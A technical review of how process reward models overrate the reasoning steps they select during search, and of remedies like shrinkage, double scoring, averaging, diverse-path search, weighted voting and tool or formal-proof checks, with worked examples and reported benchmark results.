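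Some papers define a step's value in a way that rollouts can only partly check. Cinquin and colleagues say a step has value if at least one continuation leads to a correct solution. One successful rollout shows that some continuation reaches the right answer, but failures prove little. If the generator succeeds from a step 1% of the time, there is a 53% chance that 64 rollouts will all fail.

For essays, research plans and most proofs in ordinary language, no program can check the result, so humans or models have to judge each attempt to estimate success rates. Measurement is also harder for agents that act in the world, because the environment has to be reset to the same step before each rollout.

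### Has anyone measured it on reasoning steps?

A limited literature search found no study that compares a selected step's score with its success rate in fresh rollouts. Park and colleagues compared scores with rollouts for steps that no verifier had selected, so their results give only the baseline bias. Yu and colleagues used rollouts to check whether the verifier kept a valid path, but they didn't measure how much it overrated the paths it kept. Joo and Klabjan analyzed selection bias among steps mathematically, but their experiments reported only the accuracy of final answers.

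*VinePPO* (2024) compares the predictions of a value network, which estimates expected success during reinforcement learning, with success rates from 256 rollouts per step. In one test, the researchers sampled five next steps from the same point and checked whether the network gave the highest value to the step with the best rollout results. This measures how well the network ranks steps, but not how much it overstates the value of the step it ranks first. Even 256 rollouts leave some noise. The paper counts a prediction as correct if it is within 0.05 of the observed rate, but for a step with a true value of 0.5, a perfect prediction would fall outside that range about 12% of the time.

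Existing rollouts may be enough for a first measurement. Park and colleagues sampled eight solutions per question, which gives eight candidate first steps from the same prefix, and ran eight rollouts from each step. The PRM's scores did not influence those rollouts, so comparing the top-scoring first step with the average of all eight would give the selection bias for n = 8. With 500 questions and the spread and noise of the running example, the standard error would be about 0.008 for an expected bias of 0.10. The result would apply only to first steps, which often just restate the problem and may differ too little for selection to matter.

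## What reduces the overstatement, and what does each remedy leave in place?

A remedy can correct the score reported for the chosen step, the choice itself, or both. As Park and colleagues used it, quantile calibration changed only the reported score, while PRISM is meant to correct the choice. A system that uses scores to rank candidates and to decide when to stop or backtrack needs both corrections.

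### Correcting the score

The simplest correction subtracts the expected selection bias from every score. In the running example with 16 candidates, subtracting 0.125 lowers the average winning score from 0.75 to 0.625, which is the winner's true quality. A rule such as "backtrack if the best score is below 0.65" then uses a score that is correct on average. But the correction doesn't change which step wins, because every candidate loses the same amount.

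Dalal and colleagues propose a bias correction alongside their limit on the number of candidates. In their model, the noise is equal for all candidates, so the expected bias is the same for every candidate in a pool. Subtracting it can improve a decision to stop, but it doesn't change how the candidates rank, so it can't prevent the bad choices they warn about.

The correction can change the choice when a search compares winners from pools of different sizes. Suppose one step scored 0.74 as the best of 16 and another scored 0.70 as the best of four. Subtracting the biases from the running example, 0.125 and 0.073, gives 0.615 and 0.627, which puts the second step ahead. This ranking is correct if the average quality of each pool is unknown, because a top score of 0.70 among four candidates is evidence of a better pool. If both pools are known to have a mean quality of 0.50, regression to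 the mean gives 0.62 and 0.60, and the first step is the better choice.

Shrinkage applies the formula for regression to the mean, using the reliability r and, because the true mean is unknown, the pool's average score s̄:

corrected score = s̄ + r · (s − s̄).

In the running example, this still gives 0.625 for the average winner, because s̄ equals the true mean on average. The researcher estimates r once, from rollouts on problems with known answers, and the correction then takes almost no extra computation. An error common to all candidates stays in s̄, so the baseline bias needs a separate correction.

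A single value of r is wrong for many prefixes. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 in every prefix, but the standard deviation of candidate quality is 0.15 in half the prefixes and 0.05 in the other half. The pooled r is 0.56, while the correct values are 0.69 and 0.20. With 16 candidates, the winner's corrected score is on average 0.04 too low where quality varies more and 0.07 too high where it varies less.

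Shrinkage can change the choice only if some candidates' scores are noisier than others'. A correction learned from data can also change it if steps with high scores are more likely to be wrong than steps with lower scores. In the earlier example, 2% of candidates are deceptive errors that score 0.95. With 16 candidates, a correction that learned to value these steps at zero would raise the chance of choosing a correct step from 72% to nearly 100%. Learning this correction would require enough labeled steps with such scores, but 500 random steps would contain only about ten. Calibration methods that force the corrected score to rise with the original one can't make this change.

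### Choosing with one verifier and valuing with another

In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) addressed the overestimation that Thrun and Schwartz had found in Q-learning. The method learns two sets of value estimates from different parts of the system's experience. One set is used to pick the action with the highest estimate, and the other supplies its value. If an action ranks highest in the first set by luck, that luck doesn't affect its value in the second.

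For reasoning steps, one verifier can score all 16 candidates and a second can score only the winner, for a total of 17 calls. If the second verifier is right on average and its errors are independent of the first verifier's, its score for the winner averages 0.625 in the running example. If the two verifiers' errors are correlated, part of the bias returns.

This "double estimator" is known for underestimating the value of the best available action, which is what Van Hasselt wanted to know. Its estimate of 0.625 is below that value by the regret, 0.052, but it is correct for the value of the step actually chosen.

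Keeping the second verifier out of the choice lowers the winner's true quality. If both verifiers scored every candidate and the system chose the one with the highest average score, the winner's true quality would be 0.644 instead of 0.625, but its average score would again be too high, by 0.072.

The second score is also no longer protected from selection bias once the system acts on it. Suppose the system accepts the winner only if the second verifier scores it above 0.70, and otherwise samples a new pool. It accepts about 28% of winners. Their second scores average 0.78 but their true quality averages only 0.69, so the threshold has introduced a new selection bias of 0.09.

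### Averaging several verifier calls

Averaging improves both the score and the choice, but it leaves persistent errors in place. Suppose half of the error variance in the running example is persistent, meaning that it is the same in every call, and the other half is independent between calls. With m calls per candidate, the noise variance is

0.005 + 0.005/m.

For 16 candidates, the earlier formulas give:

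| Calls per candidate | Selection bias | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.633 |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.639 |
| 8 | 0.079 | 0.641 |
| no limit | 0.072 | 0.644 |

Eight calls remove most of what averaging can remove, and no number of calls takes the bias below about 0.07.

The extra calls may still be worth the time they take. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 571 milliseconds to generate one reasoning step and 32 milliseconds for one PRM call, so about 18 calls take as long as one step. Seven extra calls for each of 16 candidates take about as long as adding six more candidates. With 22 candidates and one call each, the winner's true quality would be 0.635 and the selection bias 0.135, so averaging does slightly better on quality and much better on bias. If the entire error were persistent,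 averaging would not help, and adding candidates would be a better use of the time.

A PRM normally gives the same text the same score, so repeated calls differ only if something adds variation. A verifier that writes out its judgment can sample several judgments. For an ordinary PRM, one option is dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units and is normally used only during training. Averaging many dropout calls gives roughly the PRM's score with dropout off, so it mostly removes noise that dropout added. The spread of the scores may be more useful than their average.

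### Scoring uncertain steps again

Song and colleagues use that spread in uncertainty-aware tree search. Each round has four stages:

1. Score every candidate seven times with dropout on, and record the mean and the spread.
2. Mark a candidate as uncertain if its spread exceeds a threshold.
3. Score an uncertain candidate more often if its mean plus a bonus comes close to the best mean among the other candidates.
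4. Give candidates with higher means a larger share of the next samples.

The bonus is 0.3 · √(2 ln t / K), where t is the step number and K is the number of calls. At step 10 with seven calls, it is 0.24. With a fixed margin of 0.04 added, an uncertain candidate can qualify for more calls if its mean is up to 0.28 below the best mean. A second version of the method trains a small network to set the thresholds and budgets during the search.

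In one case from a real search, Math-Shepherd's PRM gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct step. The variance between dropout calls was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one. If we treat these as noise variances and use the prior from the running example, shrinkage lowers the scores to 0.58 and 0.74, so the correct step would score higher.

Song and colleagues' search calls the PRM again on the uncertain step instead of shrinking the scores. This helps only if the mean then falls. Their proof that losses grow slowly with the number of steps assumes that scores are right on average over the random calls, which rules out persistent error. The proof also gives every candidate the same bonus, so the bonus can't affect the ranking there, and the improvement comes from averaging alone. If all the calls agree on a wrong score, the method can't detect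 the error.

### Keeping more than one path

A search is also less likely to fail if it keeps several prefixes. In the example with 2% deceptive errors, keeping only the best of 16 candidates loses every correct step 28% of the time. Keeping the best two loses every correct step only if at least two of the 16 are deceptive, which happens 4% of the time. But if the generator makes the deceptive error 20% of the time at a particular prefix, keeping two fails there 86% of the time, and keeping four fails 40% of the time.

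Keeping w prefixes instead of one, and extending each with as many candidates as before, takes w times as much generation. The top score is still just as inflated, because keeping lower-scoring prefixes doesn't change it. A system that needs one answer must still choose one at the end.

Several copies of nearly the same path give little protection. Particle filtering, a search method borrowed from statistics, is prone to producing such copies. It extends N paths by one step each, scores them, and draws N paths with replacement, favoring those with high scores. Copies of one path with a very high score can therefore fill nearly all N places. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, try to prevent this with entropic particle filtering.

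Let wᵢ be the probability of drawing path i. The effective number of paths is 1/Σwᵢ², which equals N if all probabilities are equal and 1 if a single path takes everything. If it falls to half of N or less during the first half of the search, the method divides the scores by a temperature before it computes the probabilities. The temperature is

(N / effective number) · (1 − t/T),

where t is the current step and T the maximum number of steps.

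Suppose four paths have probabilities of 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 near the start. The effective number is 1.08, so the temperature is about 3.7. The probabilities become 0.52, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.15, and the leading path gets about two of the four places instead of nearly all of them. Because the probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the scores, the effective number is always at least 79% of N if the scores lie between 0 and 1. The method therefore needs scores on a wider scale, such as log-odds, to have any effect.

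An optional look-ahead generates one more step from each path, multiplies the path's probability by the PRM's score for that step, and then discards the step. This requires one extra generated step per path in each round. The look-ahead can expose a path that soon fails, but an error that persists from one step to the next also inflates the look-ahead score.

Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that their method can soften overconfident scores but can't correct a signal that is consistently wrong. The same PRM also picks the final solution, so that choice still favors overrated paths.

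Joo and Klabjan address similarity between paths directly. Their maximin search assumes that the PRM makes similar errors on similar texts, and measures similarity with the PRM's internal representation of each path. From the N candidates it keeps the m that maximize

sum of scores − B · √(sum of similarities over all ordered pairs).

The pairs include each path with itself, at a similarity of 1. B sets how large the systematic errors may be, and the search estimates it from how much the PRM's scores vary within each path. If the assumption holds and B is large enough, the subtracted term is the most the scores can overstate the kept set's total quality. Maximin search therefore picks the set with the highest guaranteed total quality.

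With m = 2 and B = 0.3, the penalty is 0.60 for two identical paths and 0.42 for two unrelated ones. The method therefore selects an unrelated second path over a duplicate unless the unrelated path scores more than 0.18 lower. With m = 1, the penalty equals B for every candidate, so the method doesn't change which step best-of-n selects.

Maximin search fails when the correct candidates resemble each other and the penalty leads it to select a different but wrong one. Its accuracy also depends on B. In a test on 100 problems, fixed values of B from 0.03 to 1 gave accuracies between 71% and 78%, while estimating B automatically gave 79%.

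### Lowering scores when estimates disagree

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* changes the verifier instead of the search. Its BayesianPRM has several output heads on one shared model, each estimating the success probability. A small network learns from held-out rollouts which heads are reliable for which kind of prefix, and weights them accordingly. The method then multiplies each head's weight by e^(−estimate/β), which favors the lower estimates, and reports the weighted average.

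Suppose three equally trusted heads estimate 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 for one step, and all three estimate 0.68 for another. A plain average prefers the first step, 0.70 to 0.68. Weighting the estimates with β = 0.2 lowers the first step's score to 0.58 and leaves the second's at 0.68, so the choice changes. If all the heads overrate a step equally, the weighting does not correct that error. Heads that share a model and its training data are likely to make some of the same errors.

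### How well did these methods work?

The table gives one accuracy result, in percent, for each of the four methods. The tests differ too much to rank the methods.

| Method | Test | Standard method | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-aware search | MATH-500, average of 15 generator–PRM pairs | 64.6 (beam search) | 70.6 |
| Entropic particle filtering | 128 MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.2 (particle filtering) | 66.4 |
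| Maximin search | MATH-500, Phi-3.5-mini, 64 paths | 66.4 (PRM-guided beam search) | 70.2 |
| BayesianPRM | Four benchmarks with images, whole-solution best-of-16 | 55.0 (standard PRM) | 56.5 |

These experiments measured the final accuracy of the three search methods, not the overstatement. A gain in accuracy doesn't show that the overstatement fell, because a search may choose better steps while still overrating them. The BayesianPRM paper also compared scores with 16 rollouts per prefix, and the average squared error from overestimates fell from 0.195 to 0.148. But no verifier had selected those prefixes, so this is a reduction in baseline bias.

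The result for uncertainty-aware search comes from a comparison at equal compute, with 18 PRM calls counted as one generated step. The method led the strongest alternative, a search that spreads samples over distinct approaches, by a smaller margin, 1.8 points. Removing the uncertainty estimate lowered accuracy by 2.1, 4.3 and 6.8 points with three pairs of models, which suggests that the estimate itself helps. The version with a trained controller did better still, averaging 72.4% according to the paper's results table, although the text gives 73.7%.

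In the table, entropic particle filtering solved eight more problems out of 128. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it solved one more. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, the method raised accuracy from 26.6% to 38.9% with a limit of 12,000 tokens per solution, but lowered it from 20.0% to 18.9% with a limit of 4,000. Its advantage also shrinks as the number of paths grows.

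Maximin search added about 0.3% to the running time with 16 paths. Joo and Klabjan report average improvements of 17% to 35% over PRM-guided beam search. These improvements are relative and depend heavily on AIME, where a rise from 8.9% to 16.7% counts as an 88% improvement. Averages calculated from the accuracies in their main table range from about 3% to 28%, depending on the generator and the number of paths. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the average gain is 1.9 percentage points.

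BayesianPRM's gain is modest, and a majority vote without any PRM reached 54.3% on the same benchmarks, close to the standard PRM's score. Removing either the learned trust in the heads or the preference for low estimates lowered the score by 0.6 to 0.8 points. The extra heads are small, but the method needs a second round of training on held-out rollouts.

### Voting instead of taking the top score

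A vote over final answers depends on many solutions, so a single overrated one rarely decides it. In the example with 2% deceptive errors, if the candidates are whole solutions, the top-scoring one of 64 is right only 27% of the time. If the correct answer appears in 40% of solutions and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, a majority vote over the same 64 is almost always right.

A vote fails when the generator produces one wrong answer more often than the correct one. If the wrong answer appears in 45% of solutions and the correct answer in 30%, sampling more solutions makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong one. A good verifier could still find a correct solution.

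Weighted voting uses both sources of evidence. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive the best weight for a solution with score s:

ln[P(s | correct) / P(s | wrong)] + ln[q(m − 1)/(1 − q)].

Here q is the generator's chance of solving the problem, and m is the number of different answers. With q = 0.4 and m = 5, the second term is 0.98. If a score is four times as likely for a wrong solution as for a correct one, the first term is −1.39 and the weight is −0.41, so the solution is evidence against its own answer. Choosing the top-scoring solution ignores this evidence, and adding up raw scores treats it as weak support for the answer.

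They estimated such weights for 35 combinations of five generators and seven PRMs. The version that usually did best uses the log-odds of the score minus a tuned threshold. On average, it surpassed voting with raw scores while using 37% as many solutions on MATH and 21% as many on MATH500. These percentages exclude the solutions used for calibration, which for MATH500 required 112 solutions to each of 100 questions with known answers. A new generator or PRM needs its own calibration because the best weights differed greatly between generator-PRM pairs.

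Kuang and colleagues assume that solutions are independent and that all wrong answers are equally likely. Solutions from a guided search often share their first steps, so they are not independent. The second assumption fails when one wrong answer is more common than the others. The log-odds version also gives the largest weight to the highest score, so wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly still get the strongest votes, although each gets only one.

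The winning share of a vote has its own selection bias. If a generator gives each of two answers half the time, the leading answer in a sample of eight gets 64% of the votes on average. Voting also requires short answers that a program can compare, so it can't directly choose among reasoning steps written in ordinary language, and can only replace step selection or come after it.

### Checking steps with tools or formal proof

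A calculator, a computer algebra system or a set of program tests can reject some wrong steps without a learned score. Suppose a tool rejects 60% of the wrong steps, including 60% of the deceptive ones, and never rejects a correct step. With 16 candidates and 2% deceptive errors, the chance of choosing a correct step rises from 72% to 88%. If the deceptive steps are correct calculations based on a misreading of the problem, the tool rejects none of them and the chance stays at 72%.

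Formal proof covers more kinds of error. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts an argument only if every inference follows fixed logical rules, so a fluent but invalid step doesn't pass. Checking a step usually takes little work compared with translating it into formal language, which may take a generator many attempts.

The translation can also be wrong. A proof assistant certifies the formal statement, which may be easier to prove than the original problem. If a system samples many translations and keeps the first that passes, it favors translations that are easy to prove, including mistaken ones. Program tests have a similar weakness: if they miss a fault, more attempts give faulty programs more chances to pass.

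Even a perfect check shows only that a step is valid, so it would accept the hopeless plan to add 99 fractions over the common denominator 99!·100!. If several candidates pass, the system still needs a score to choose the most promising one, and the highest score is again likely to be too high.
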